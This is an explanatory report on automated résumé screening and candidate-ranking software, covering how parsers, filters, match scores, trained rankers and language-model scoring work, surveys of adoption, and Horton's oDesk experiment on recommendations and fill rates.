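# Automated résumé screening and candidate ranking: effects on fill rates and labour-market efficiency

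## How employers fill vacancies and how a tool's effect is measured

Automated résumé screening uses software to sort job applications, either before a recruiter reads them or instead of a recruiter reading them. Related programs search databases for people who have not applied, score and rank those who have, or conduct a first interview. Some employers adopt these tools to cut the hours their recruiters spend on each hire, others because they cannot fill their jobs, and others because they are unhappy with the people they have been choosing. A tool that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others. The market is large, with 7.7 million US job openings in October 2026 and 5.4 million hires that month, according to the official figures in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

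### One vacancy, from posting to retention

A vacancy is a job opening that an employer has posted and is trying to fill. The official US survey counts a vacancy only if a specific position exists, work can start within 30 days, and the employer is actively looking outside its own workplace (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013, *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*). Jobs open only to internal transfers or promotions do not count.

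Suppose a wholesaler needs an accounts clerk and has nobody to promote. It writes an advertisement and decides on the duties, the pay and the experience it will ask for. In a review of research on job search and hiring, the economists Bartik and Stuart (2022) point out that these standards, and the employer's willingness to relax them, partly determine how hard the search will be. Software can already help at this stage by drafting the advertisement, sending it to job boards and selecting which jobseekers see it.

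The wholesaler can then wait for applications or look for candidates itself, which recruiters call sourcing. It can ask staff for referrals, pay an agency, or search online profiles and invite people to apply. Those who apply after an invitation are called recruited applicants, and the rest are organic applicants. Recommendation software is used at this stage to suggest people to invite.

Applications arrive in an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to store, search and process them. Some employers use it mainly for storage. Others set it to extract job titles and dates from each résumé and to remove anyone who lacks a required licence. Screening often runs in rounds, as Bartik and Stuart describe, with a coarse first pass followed by closer assessment through tests, work samples or reference calls. Employers mostly use filtering and scoring tools for the first pass.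 The result is a shortlist of people to interview. A ranking can shape that shortlist without rejecting anyone, because a recruiter with 150 applications and one afternoon to read them may never reach the bottom half of the list.

A manager or, more recently, an AI system interviews the shortlisted candidates. The wholesaler makes an offer, which the candidate may refuse. Even if the candidate accepts, there can be a long wait before the job starts. The US government's 80-day hiring model, as charted by ARC (a Treasury office that handles hiring for federal agencies), allows 3 days for the tentative offer, 10 for security and other checks, 2 for the official offer and 14 for the wait until the first working day. Faster résumé screening does not shorten these 29 days, because they come after the candidate is chosen. The clerk then starts work and stays or leaves. Some employers feed records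 of what happened after hiring back into the software as examples of good and bad hires.

### Why vacancies stay open when people apply

In any given month, millions of unemployed people cannot find jobs while millions of vacancies go unfilled (Ryan, 2023, *Responses of Unemployment to Productivity Changes for a General Matching Technology*). This is partly because of search costs, the time and money employers and jobseekers spend finding each other, and the screening cost, the time and money an employer spends assessing one applicant. Bartik and Stuart cite a US survey from the late 1990s in which recruiting cost an average of more than $4,000 per hire.

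Both costs matter mainly because a résumé does not show how well a person would do the job, and it shows even less about whether the person would accept an offer. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) documents large and lasting differences in output between people who do identical work. Employers therefore have good reason to be selective, but all their ways of selecting are expensive.

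Horton (2012), in *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*, turned this into a small model, written while he worked for the online freelance market oDesk. An employer has a pool of applicants, each with some probability of suiting the job, and pays a fixed screening cost for every one it assesses. It decides beforehand how many to assess, and it fills the vacancy if at least one of them turns out to be suitable. In the simplest case every applicant has the same probability q, and the chance of filling the vacancy after screening n people is

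1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 5%. Screening ten people gives a 40% chance of a hire, screening twenty gives 64%, and screening thirty gives 79%. Each batch adds less than the one before because the employer needs only one suitable person and may already have found one. At some point, screening another applicant is no longer worth the effort, so the employer rationally stops, even with applications unread and a fair chance of hiring nobody.

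In a hypothetical case, filling a job is worth $2,000 to the employer and each assessment costs $50. It is then worth assessing 14 applicants, which gives a 51% chance of filling the vacancy. If the cost falls to $25 per assessment, it is worth assessing 28 applicants, and the chance rises to 76%. The employer spends $700 in both cases, so cheaper screening improves its chance of making a hire but doesn't save it any money.

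If only 14 people had applied, the employer would already have been assessing all of them, so cheaper screening would save it $350 but leave its chance of a hire at 51%. The tool fills more jobs only when an employer receives more applications than it can read; otherwise it just saves money. An employer that can already read every application would benefit more from finding more applicants, which Horton's model treats as a separate choice with a lump-sum cost. Recruiting enlarges the pool and raises its average quality, but an employer that finds it too expensive will accept the lower chance of a hire. A tool that recommends candidates lowers this recruiting cost, whereas one that scores applications lowers the screening cost.

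In older models of hiring, employers consider applicants one at a time and take the first who is good enough. Horton objects that such models cannot easily explain why employers give up, because if another applicant is always on the way and past effort is already spent, there is no reason to stop. Giving up makes sense if the applicant pool forms soon after the job is posted and then stays fixed, which fits the market he studies and, judging by the studies he cites, much ordinary hiring too. However, every suitable applicant in his model is worth the same to the employer, so the model can't predict whether easier screening produces better hires.

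### What counts as an improvement

The fill rate is the share of vacancies that end in at least one hire within a set time. The time limit matters because a job still open after 30 days may fill on the fortieth. Dividing the 5.4 million hires in national statistics by the 7.7 million openings does not give the fill rate. The survey counts openings on one day at the end of the month but hires throughout it, and many jobs open and fill in between. Davis and colleagues found that 42% of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. The vacancy yield, their term for hires in a month per opening at the end of the previous month, averaged 3.1 in construction, whereas a fill rate cannot exceed 100%.

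Time to fill runs from the posting of a vacancy to an accepted offer, but not all employers use those start and end points. Hinton (2024), in *Updated Guidance and Reporting Requirements for Time to Hire*, asks US federal agencies for five intervals. One begins when a manager confirms the need for a hire, before the job is advertised, and ends on the first day of work. Another begins with the application and ends at the tentative offer. A vendor's claim to have cut hiring time by a third is hard to interpret unless one knows which interval it refers to. The average can also mislead, because only filled vacancies have a time to fill. If 50 of 100 vacancies fill in 30 days each, and a new tool then helps fill ten of the remaining, more difficult ones in 90 days each, the average rises from 30 days to 40 although no job took longer to fill than before.

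Match quality is how well a hire works out. Bartik and Stuart define it theoretically as the combined net benefit to employer and worker. Nobody observes that benefit, so researchers use performance, tenure or ratings instead. Each is only a partial measure. Tenure, for example, can mislead because people stay in poor jobs when they have no alternative, and good workers leave for better offers.

These three measures describe single vacancies or hires. Matching efficiency describes a whole labour market: it is the number of hires that the market produces from a given number of vacancies and jobseekers. Economists usually write it as the term A in a matching function,

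M = A · U^α · V^(1−α)

where M is the number of hires in a period, U the number of jobseekers, V the number of vacancies and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly hires respond to each side. If U and V both double, so does M. Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, the standard survey of the subject, judged values of α between 0.5 and 0.7 plausible.

Suppose a town has 400 jobseekers and 100 vacancies, α is 0.5 and A is 0.3. The town then makes 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60 hires a month. If A rises by a tenth, to 0.33, and the numbers of jobseekers and vacancies stay the same, hires rise to 66. The monthly chance that a vacancy fills, M/V, rises from 60% to 66%, and a jobseeker's chance of finding work, M/U, rises from 15% to 16.5%. In a steady market, the average life of a vacancy is the inverse of its chance of filling, so it falls from about 1.67 months to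 1.52. A claim that hiring software makes the labour market more efficient means that it raises A, which benefits both employers and jobseekers.

Such a claim is hard to test because A is whatever part of hiring the numbers of jobseekers and vacancies don't explain. Davis and colleagues show that US employers made far fewer hires from 2008 to 2011 than the usual function implied, and they attribute about a quarter of the function's errors to how hard employers were recruiting. The formula is used partly for convenience. It fits the data well, but Petrongolo and Pissarides found no convincing explanation for its form, and *Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity* (2024), a study of a Japanese platform for short-term work, drops the assumption that α is constant. The function also counts all hires equally, regardless of how long the jobs last.

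A tool can easily improve one of these measures and worsen another. Suppose an employer fills 50 of 100 vacancies, and 40 of those hires stay for at least a year. With a new tool, it fills 60, and 42 stay that long. The fill rate rises by ten percentage points, but one-year retention falls from 80% to 70%. The employer gains two more lasting hires and eight more failed ones. Whether it is better off depends on the cost of a failed hire, which is low for a week of data entry and high for a head of finance. A better result for one employer also does not imply a higher A, since another firm may otherwise have hired the same person.

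### Reading an experiment

Comparing employers that use a tool with employers that do not is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because the two groups differed to begin with. Davis and colleagues estimate that workplaces with stable employment fill about 1% to 2% of their open jobs per day, compared with more than 10% at workplaces growing by at least 7% in a month. If fast-growing firms are also the most likely to buy hiring software, the software will look very effective even if it does nothing. Comparing one employer before and after adoption is also unreliable, because the job market and the employer's own standards change in the meantime. Hoffman and Stanton raise the problem for employee referrals. Referred workers stay longer, but that may only be because firms hold other applicants to a different standard.

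A randomised experiment removes these differences by assigning the tool to vacancies at random. With enough vacancies, the two groups are alike on average, even in unrecorded ways, so a gap in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. In Horton's experiment, random assignment took place just after the employer posted the job, so it could not affect the job description or the required skills.

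The comparison has to keep every vacancy in its randomly assigned group, including those whose employers ignored the tool. Dropping them would reintroduce selection bias, because employers who use a tool are probably keener to hire. Most experiments therefore measure the effect of offering a tool rather than using it. If the offer raises the fill rate by 4 percentage points and half of employers take it up, the effect on those employers is about 8 points, assuming the offer changes nothing for the rest.

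Studies report a change in fill rate either in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate, and readers often confuse the two. A rise from 20% to 24% is an increase of 4 percentage points, or of 20%, since 4 is a fifth of 20. A 4-point increase means that the tool fills one extra job for every 25 vacancies that get it. The same increase is a smaller percentage when the starting rate is higher. A rise from 80% to 84% is also 4 points, but only 5%.

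Sample size also affects how precisely an experiment can measure the effect. With 1,000 vacancies in each group, the 95% confidence interval around that 4-point gain runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, or from 2% to 38% of the starting rate. With 5,000 in each group, it narrows to 2.4 to 5.6 points. Splitting the sample by type of job widens the interval again, so a finding of "no effect" in a small subgroup may mean only that the experiment had too few vacancies to detect one.

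Most experiments with random assignment take place inside one company or on one online platform, so random assignment alone does not make their results general. Hoffman and Stanton devote a section of their survey to the difficulty of drawing conclusions about the labour market from a single firm. Horton's model suggests which local details to check before applying a result elsewhere: the number of applicants, the cost of assessing each one, and the employer's loss if the job stays empty.

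## The screening and ranking tools employers use

The term "AI hiring tool" can refer to anything from a yes-or-no question about work permits to software that contacts potential candidates on an employer's behalf. Several of these tools show a percentage beside each applicant's name, but the percentages can measure different things. One may estimate how many of the stated requirements an applicant meets, and another how likely a recruiter is to click on the applicant's profile. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of the field, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that treating them all as one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. Employers can also run several tools in sequence, so that an applicant screened out by one never reaches the next.

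### Parsers, filters and match scores

A parser converts a résumé file into a database record. It extracts the text, splits it into blocks such as education and work history, and assigns job titles, employers and dates to separate fields. The recruiter sees a tidy profile and may never open the original file. Columns, tables and unusual headings can cause errors because the parser relies on the layout to match dates to jobs.

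Suppose an applicant named Joan Pratt applies in December 2026 to be the wholesaler's accounts clerk. She kept the books at a builders' merchant from June 2018 to June 2024, then spent eight months caring for her father. Since February 2025 she has been the office administrator at a dental practice, where she also does the accounts. She has nearly eight years of relevant experience. Her résumé puts the dates in a narrow left-hand column and the jobs in a wide right-hand one. The parser extracts the left column first, attaches the top pair of dates to the dental practice and leaves the other pair unattached. Her record therefore shows one year and ten months of experience. The wholesaler asks for three years, so the system rejects her, and the recruiter has no reason to suspect a mistake.

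A filter tests one field of an applicant's record against a fixed condition and rejects those who fail. A knock-out question applies the same kind of test to an answer on the application form. Recruiters then see only the applicants who passed, or also get a folder of rejections that they don't have to review. *Key findings* on automated recruitment, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes employers who start with yes-or-no "kill questions" about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. Such a rule is hard to object to when the law imposes the requirement.

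Other rules are guesses about ability. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed executives about the software they use to screen applicants. For low- and mid-skill jobs, 48% of those using it filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months, on the theory that recent experience means better skills. This rule would have removed Pratt even if the parser had read her dates correctly, and the software has no information about why she stopped work.

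In the same survey, 94% of employers with such a system said it filtered out people who could do a low- or mid-skill job but did not fit the exact criteria, although that total includes those who answered only "sometimes". This happens partly because employers reuse old advertisements. For these jobs, 72% said they make few or no changes to the existing advertisement, so requirements pile up from one vacancy to the next.

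Knock-out questions become riskier when applicants answer in their own words. *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, describes a test on one of them, Talenteria. The investigators asked which coding languages the applicant knew and entered Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. The applicant named three of the five, plus Rust and SQL. The software marked this "No match" and listed the two missing languages and the unexpected extra ones as the reasons. Talenteria (2026) replied that it intends knock-out questions for strict requirements such as licences and that few of its customers use them. Privacy International points out that the set-up page did not mention this.

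A keyword match score is more forgiving than a filter because one missing item doesn't end the application. The software takes a list of terms from the advertisement, gives each a weight and adds up the weights of those it finds in the résumé. Pratt's result might look like this:

| Term in the advertisement | Weight | Wording in Pratt's résumé | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable | 30 | "purchase ledger" | 0 |
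| Bank reconciliation | 20 | "reconciled the bank monthly" | 0 |
| Excel | 20 | "Excel" | 20 |
| Invoicing | 15 | "invoicing" | 15 |
| Sage | 15 | "Sage" | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **50** |

Purchase ledger is the usual British name for accounts payable, so Pratt has all five skills but scores 50%. The recruiter sees 150 names sorted by score and has time to read 40 résumés. If the fortieth person scored 65%, the recruiter won't reach Pratt's résumé. An applicant who has never kept accounts but copied the advertisement's phrases scores 100%.

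Newer match scores compare meaning as well as exact words. A model converts the advertisement and the résumé into two long lists of numbers, a and b, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two texts cover the same subject. This would probably help Pratt, since "purchase ledger" and "accounts payable" appear in similar contexts and so get similar numbers. But an auditor who has inspected many purchase ledgers but never run one would also score well.

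A match score also depends on how the employer sets up the job. On Manatal, the second platform Privacy International tested, the investigators added a requirement for proficiency in any one of six languages, including English. The applicant's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the résumé listed no language skills. Differences between scores from two vacancies, or from before and after such a change, may therefore reflect the job settings more than the applicants.

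Losses also accumulate when applications pass through several tools. If a parser, a filter and a match score each screen out 15% of the qualified applicants who reach them, 39% are gone by the end. Pratt is out of the running regardless, but the effect on the wholesaler depends on how many qualified people applied. If 40 did, about 25 remain and it should still fill the job easily. If only three did, fewer than two remain on average, and there is about a 6% chance that none do, assuming the losses are independent.

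### Rankers trained on past choices

People choose the weights in a keyword score, whereas a trained ranker learns them from records of earlier vacancies. Its designers supply facts about each job and candidate, such as shared skills, distance and years of experience, along with a label recording what happened next (a click, an invitation or a hire). The model adjusts its weights until its predictions fit those labels as closely as possible, then ranks new candidates by their predicted chance of the labelled outcome. The recruiter sees an ordered list, possibly without being told which outcome the ranking is based on.

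Clicks are plentiful, which makes them attractive as training data. But as Zhao and Wei point out, click rates mix together how often people see a candidate, what recruiters like, whether the candidate is qualified and how the page is laid out. The effect of position alone can be large, because

P(click) = P(seen) × P(click if seen)

Two equally suitable clerks can get very different click rates because of where they appear in a list. Suppose 90% of recruiters see the first clerk, at the top, and 10% see the second, on the third page. If 30% of the recruiters who see either clerk click, the click rates will be 27% and 3%, and a model trained on them will rate the first clerk as nine times as promising. Engineers can reduce this error by shuffling some lists at random or by giving extra weight to clicks on low-placed candidates. The model will then better estimate what recruiters click on,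 but that could be a famous former employer or a friendly photograph rather than suitability for the job.

Past hires, used as a training label, record the employer's careful decision and the candidate's acceptance, but not how well the person then did the job. Suppose a firm has had 1,000 applicants, half of them with degrees, and hired 40 of the graduates (8%) and 10 of the others (2%). After a year, 28 of the 40 graduates (70%) and 8 of the 10 others (80%) are doing well. A model that predicts hiring only from whether an applicant has a degree will rate graduates four times as highly, even though the graduates hired did slightly worse in the job.

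Training on performance has a different problem, which is that job outcomes are known only for people who were hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The firm made an exception for the ten non-graduates it hired, so they were probably unusual, and it can learn little from their 80% about the 490 it turned down. To collect the missing evidence, an employer has to hire some people it would normally have rejected.

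A ranker trained on past choices can still be useful. If a firm's recruiters chose well, automatically imitating their choices saves many hours, but the firm can't use the ranker to tell whether they chose well.

### Searching for people who have not applied

Search tools use a job description or a recruiter's query to find people in online profiles or in the employer's records of past applicants. Recruiters call searching past applicants "rediscovery". Searches of very large databases usually have two stages. A fast, crude search might cut a million profiles to two thousand, and a slower ranker then sorts these and displays the top few dozen. According to Zhao and Wei, LinkedIn was running a system with several such layers by 2017. If the fast search misses a profile because its owner wrote "bookkeeper" instead of "accounts clerk", the ranker cannot recover it.

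Old records are another weakness, since the person may have moved, retrained or retired. Applicants have at least shown interest, whereas a search tool has to estimate both whether the employer would want the person and whether the person would reply. Zhao and Wei distinguish these as qualification and preference. A tool that optimises only for replies will favour people who answer messages.

Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, sells scoring and search features in the same product. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's summary of the company's filings in a discrimination lawsuit, describes three of these features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a requisition, the employer's internal record of the job it wants to fill. Fetch finds past applicants and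 shows them to recruiters. Workday told the court that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

Workday has a legal interest in stressing these differences, but they also matter in practice. Someone whom Candidate Skills Match underrates may lose a job they applied for, while someone whom Fetch overlooks misses an invitation to a job they may never have heard of. Fetch lowers the recruiting cost in Horton's model and the other two lower the screening cost, so evidence that one of them fills more jobs would not show that the others do.

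### Games, language-model scores and agents

Some employers want evidence that a résumé can't supply, especially about school-leavers and graduates with little work history. Game-based tests record how applicants play short computer games, such as how fast they react or how much risk they take. Software converts these measurements into scores for traits such as attention and compares them with a target profile. The recruiter typically sees a fit score or a pass mark. In one of the ICO's examples, a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality test.

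The weak point of game-based assessments is the target profile that candidates are compared with. Some vendors, including pymetrics, have built it from how a client's successful employees played the games. This assumes that whatever distinguishes those employees in the games also makes them good at the job. Employers told the UK Information Commissioner's Office that automated recruitment had improved retention, but the regulator was studying their processes and did not check outcomes.

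Language models have made it possible to score a résumé against written criteria without any training records from the employer. The software sends the model the résumé, the job description and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for marking each one. The model returns marks and a short explanation. Talenteria used to apply broad default criteria such as skills and education, which customers could change. It now extracts more specific ones, such as a named certificate, from each job description. The score and explanation shown to the recruiter can be hard to reconcile. Privacy International received a Talenteria summary with a score of 7 out of 10 for an applicant described as lacking depth in the subject and having under three years of relevant experience, against a seven-year threshold for a higher mark.

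Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group tested such scores. In January and February 2026, it opened free trial accounts on Talenteria and Manatal and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied to them repeatedly, each using a plain résumé of their own and another that ChatGPT wrote from their work history and the full advertisement.

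On Talenteria, ten identical applications with the legal officer's own résumé scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the same job, and two fell below the pass mark of 6. The platform also applied the pass mark inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Manatal's scores were more consistent, with eight of the ten technologist applications at 28%. In Talenteria's video interviews, which use an AI interviewer, the legal officer's scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0 when repeated word for word.

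The ChatGPT résumés scored higher on both platforms. On Talenteria, the technologist's own résumé scored between 1.9 and 3.3, and the ChatGPT version scored 4.4 or 4.57. On Manatal, the ChatGPT version scored as high as 78%, although its education section contained a placeholder instead of a degree.

Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but the test cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from that of tailoring. ChatGPT had the job advertisement, while the staff members' own résumés only listed their education and jobs. Talenteria's explanation, that a résumé tailored to the advertisement contains more matching terms, would explain the gap even if AI authorship had no effect. Language models may also score machine-written prose higher, a possibility that *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines. The testers needed a human-written résumé tailored just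 as closely to the job to separate the two effects.

One likely cause of the inconsistent scores is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. An employer could score each résumé nine times and take the average, which would cut the random spread to about a third. Talenteria correctly objects that human reviewers also disagree about the same résumé. Privacy International did not measure how much they disagree, so its test does not show that the software is less consistent than people. The test also covered only two applicants and two jobs. Talenteria has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, so the exact numbers may be out of date, and it now lets recruiters override the score. An employer can repeat the test on its own system in an afternoon.

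Agents automate the most, carrying out a series of steps with little human input. Zhao and Wei reserve the term "recruiting agent" for software that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search and chooses its next step based on what it has found. They grade permissions from observing and recommending up to preparing and executing. An agent with permission to prepare could draft the wholesaler's messages to twenty nearby bookkeepers, but would need permission to execute before sending them. The recruiter may get back a shortlist or replies from people the agent has already contacted. A shortlist can look convincing even if the agent relied on an outdated profile or missed half the suitable people in town. None of the 40 representative works on recruitment software that Zhao and Wei catalogued established that software could safely make the final hiring decision.

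### How many employers use them

Privacy International reports that an estimated 90% of employers use automated systems to rank or reject applicants. It links to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), a contributed article that presents one vendor's AI interviewer. The article's wording closely follows Fuller and colleagues' 2021 report, which appears to be the claim's source.

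Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, all at organisations with at least 50 employees. Of these, 63% said that their organisation had a recruitment management system, the report's term for software that can score and filter applicants. In the report, 94% of employers used "their" system to filter or rank people for low- and mid-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. These figures are consistent with the first only if they describe the 63% who had a system, which would mean that about 59% of the employers surveyed filtered or ranked applicants by software. The report's summary instead has "more than 90% of employers in our survey", and American City & County's *Recruiting 'hidden workers' can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity* has more than 90% of employers. The survey also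 counted simple rules, such as rejecting anyone without a licence, so the 59% does not measure AI use.

Official figures for AI are far lower. In a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The survey asked about 15 functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The third most common was information technology, at 41% of the firms that used AI. At most 41% of those firms therefore used it for human resources, or about 7% of all firms, and that includes uses unrelated to hiring. In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to the official portal data.europa.eu.

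These numbers are compatible with the 59% because they measure different things. The Census survey gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain, and many small firms seldom hire. When Bonney and colleagues weight firms by employment, the 18% rises to 32%, which is probably closer to what a jobseeker encounters. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, and definitions differ between surveys. A Federal Reserve comparison (2026) includes another survey of firms that put employment-weighted AI adoption at 78% in November 2025.

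Surveys of people who work in hiring fall in between. The Society for Human Resource Management, a trade body, found that the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks, which can include writing advertisements, rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025 (cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026). In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), an academic study with 1,725 survey respondents, about 12% said they used an applicant tracking system for all screening, another 30% said they did so frequently, and 20% said they never did. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a survey of German companies, candidate screening was among the most common uses of AI in personnel departments, but over 20% of respondents said their department used no AI.

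The highest adoption figure comes from Jobscan, which sells help with tailoring résumés to applicant tracking systems and found that 99% of Fortune 500 companies have one. An employer can have such a system without using it to rank or reject applicants. The applicants suing Workday described their experiences with roughly 600 employers, and by Workday's count only 112 of those had switched on any of the three disputed features.

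## Recommending candidates to employers: the effect on fill rates

The best-known evidence that hiring software fills more jobs comes from Horton's experiment on the freelance market oDesk. The software suggested people whom an employer could invite to apply but did not read applications, so it reduced the work of recruiting but not of screening. It substantially increased the fill rate only for technical jobs such as programming. Across all the jobs in the experiment, the fill rate hardly changed. Other researchers sometimes omit this restriction. For example, *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a theoretical study of competing employers, cites the experiment as proof that recommendations substantially increase the fill rate, without limiting the claim to technical jobs.

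### Six names in a pop-up window

Businesses used oDesk to hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, data entry, design and writing. Freelancers applied with a cover letter and a price. Employers could also search freelancers' profiles and invite people to apply, but only about one in five employers in the experiment's control group did so.

In June 2011, oDesk began showing recommendations to some employers who were posting their first job on the site. Software assigned each vacancy at random as soon as the employer had posted it. Over the summer, 5,629 vacancies went into the treatment group and 5,785 into the control group, 11,414 in all. Treated employers saw a pop-up window with about six freelancers, whom an algorithm had chosen on three criteria:

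- **Relevance** was the overlap between the skills the job required and the skills in the freelancer's profile. For a job that asked for PHP, MySQL and JavaScript, someone who listed all three beat someone who listed one.
- **Ability** was a weighted sum of the freelancer's skill-test scores, feedback ratings and past earnings on the site.
- **Availability** was a guess from recent behaviour. A freelancer who had just finished a project or was applying for other jobs probably had time to spare.

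The algorithm made no recommendations when it found no suitable candidates. The ability score must have favoured established freelancers, since newcomers had no ratings or earnings to add up.

The window showed each person's photograph, skills, average rating and hourly rate, and a click brought up more, including test results and comments from past employers. The employer could invite any number of them but could not save the list for later. After closing the window, treated employers had the same site and search tools as everyone else. Invited freelancers got the same email whether the employer had found them in the window or through a search, and they could ignore it.

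Since the pop-up appeared only once, when the employer posted the job, any invitations it prompted had to go out quickly. Horton therefore counts invitations sent within an hour of posting as "early" and uses them to measure the effect of the recommendations.

### A gain for technical jobs only

A job counted as filled if the employer hired at least one person and spent some money on the work. In his 2012 working paper, Horton reports the fill rates for technical jobs and for all jobs. The treated rate for non-technical jobs in this table is calculated from his other figures.

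| Vacancies | Control group | Shown recommendations | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 21.1% | 24.6% | +3.5 | 0.003 |
| Non-technical | 23.7% | 21.8% (derived) | −1.9 | about 0.07 (derived) |
| All | 22.5% | 23.0% | +0.5 | 0.496 |

A fill rate of 23.0% among 5,629 treated vacancies means about 1,295 filled jobs. About 594 of these were technical (24.6% of 2,415), which leaves about 701 filled jobs among the 3,214 non-technical vacancies, or 21.8%. The working paper's abstract reports no effect on non-technical vacancies, although Horton mentions in the text that their fill rate was lower. Employers who saw recommendations filled about 85 more technical vacancies than they would have at the control group's rate, and about 60 fewer non-technical ones.

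The working paper reports that the fill rate for technical jobs rose 3.5 percentage points from 21.1%, an increase of nearly 17%. The published version, *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017), reports 20%, again for technical jobs only. Its abstract gives neither the two fill rates behind the new figure nor a reason for the change. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, and the experiment does not support quoting 20% as a precise effect. The standard error in the working paper is 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.9 points, or from 5% to 28% of the starting rate.

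### What one more applicant is worth

To explain how six names could change the fill rate, Horton uses a smooth version of the screening formula, 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose an employer has already screened a applicants, each with probability q of suiting the job, and found a match with probability h(a). Screening slightly more applicants, da, turns up a match with probability q·da. But the extra match is useful only if the employer has not found one already, which has probability 1 − h(a). The fill rate therefore grows at the rate

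h′(a) = [1 − h(a)] · q

and the solution that starts from zero is

h(a) = 1 − exp(−qa)

Technical jobs in the control group received 10.88 applications on average, and the working paper's estimate of q for them is 0.02239. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a fill rate of 21.6%, close to the actual 21.1%. This agreement is unsurprising, since Horton estimated q from the same fill rates. The formula is more useful for working out what a better applicant would add.

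Employers in the experiment hired about 8% of the recruited applicants and 2% of the organic ones. If a recruited applicant has roughly a 0.08 chance of suiting the job, adding one would raise the exponent from 0.244 to 0.324 and the predicted fill rate from 21.6% to 27.6%. That is about the same effect as adding three and a half organic applicants. The 8% hiring rate is only a proxy for the chance that an applicant is suitable, because it pools both kinds of job and because employers may reject a suitable applicant for a better one.

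oDesk's records also support the model's assumption that employers choose from a pool. If employers stopped looking once they had found someone, they would rarely open the application that arrived just after the successful one. In fact they opened it about 85% of the time, as often as the one that arrived just before.

### Too few invitations to explain the gain

The recommendations led to more invitations. Among technical jobs, the share of employers who sent one within the first hour rose from 15.1% to 20.3%. Across all jobs, later invitations did not fall significantly, so the pop-up seems to have added invitations rather than just bringing them forward.

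However, 5 extra employers in every 100 is a small increase to account for 3.5 more filled jobs. If each of those employers gained one recruited applicant, which according to the model raises the chance of filling a job by 6 percentage points, the overall fill rate would rise by 0.3 points. They may have invited several people each. In the control group, about a quarter of the technical employers who sent early invitations hired someone they had invited. At that rate, the extra employers would make about 1.3 more hires per 100 vacancies. Hires of early recruits actually rose by a similar amount, from 3.7% to 4.8% of vacancies.

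The other two-thirds or so of the gain came from organic applicants, whom technical employers hired for 21.9% of vacancies with recommendations and 19.5% without. Horton attributes this to recruited applicants drawing employers' attention to the rest. When an invited freelancer applied, the employer got an email, and an employer who logged in to read that application could read the others with little extra effort. A similar effect is possible in the model, because an employer who expects too little from the organic applicants to read any of their applications may start reading once better candidates are in the pool.

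He looks for this effect in the order in which applications arrived. The four people who applied just before an invited freelancer were more likely than usual to get an interview and to get the job. For comparison, he took vacancies where the invited freelancer had declined and simulated when the application would have arrived. There was no similar increase before these simulated arrivals. People who applied just after a real arrival got noticeably fewer interviews, which suggests that some of the extra attention to earlier applicants was shifted from later ones.

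This is decent evidence that an invited applicant can help others, but the size of the implied effect is still a problem. If the whole benefit to organic applicants came from the 5 employers in 100 who sent an early invitation because of the pop-up, those employers' chance of hiring an organic applicant must have risen by about 46 percentage points. Horton makes a similar calculation for hires of any kind and gets 65 points, with a standard error of 22. With a 65-point increase, an employer with a one-in-five chance of filling a job would have a better than four-in-five chance after looking at six profiles. Horton acknowledges that the estimate seems very large and notes that much smaller values are plausible.

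The pop-up may have affected even employers who invited nobody. Seeing six capable programmers with their hourly rates might show a first-time employer what to look for and what to pay, and make the project seem more feasible. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the invitations, because every treated employer for whom the algorithm found candidates saw both the profiles and the invitation buttons.

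The technical result could also be due to chance, because the more groups researchers split a sample into, the more likely one is to show a "significant" effect by accident. Horton addresses this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of comparisons. With two groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The technical result has a p-value of 0.003, so it would remain significant with as many as 16 comparisons. A separate test rejects the hypothesis that recommendations had the same effect on both kinds of job (p = 0.001).

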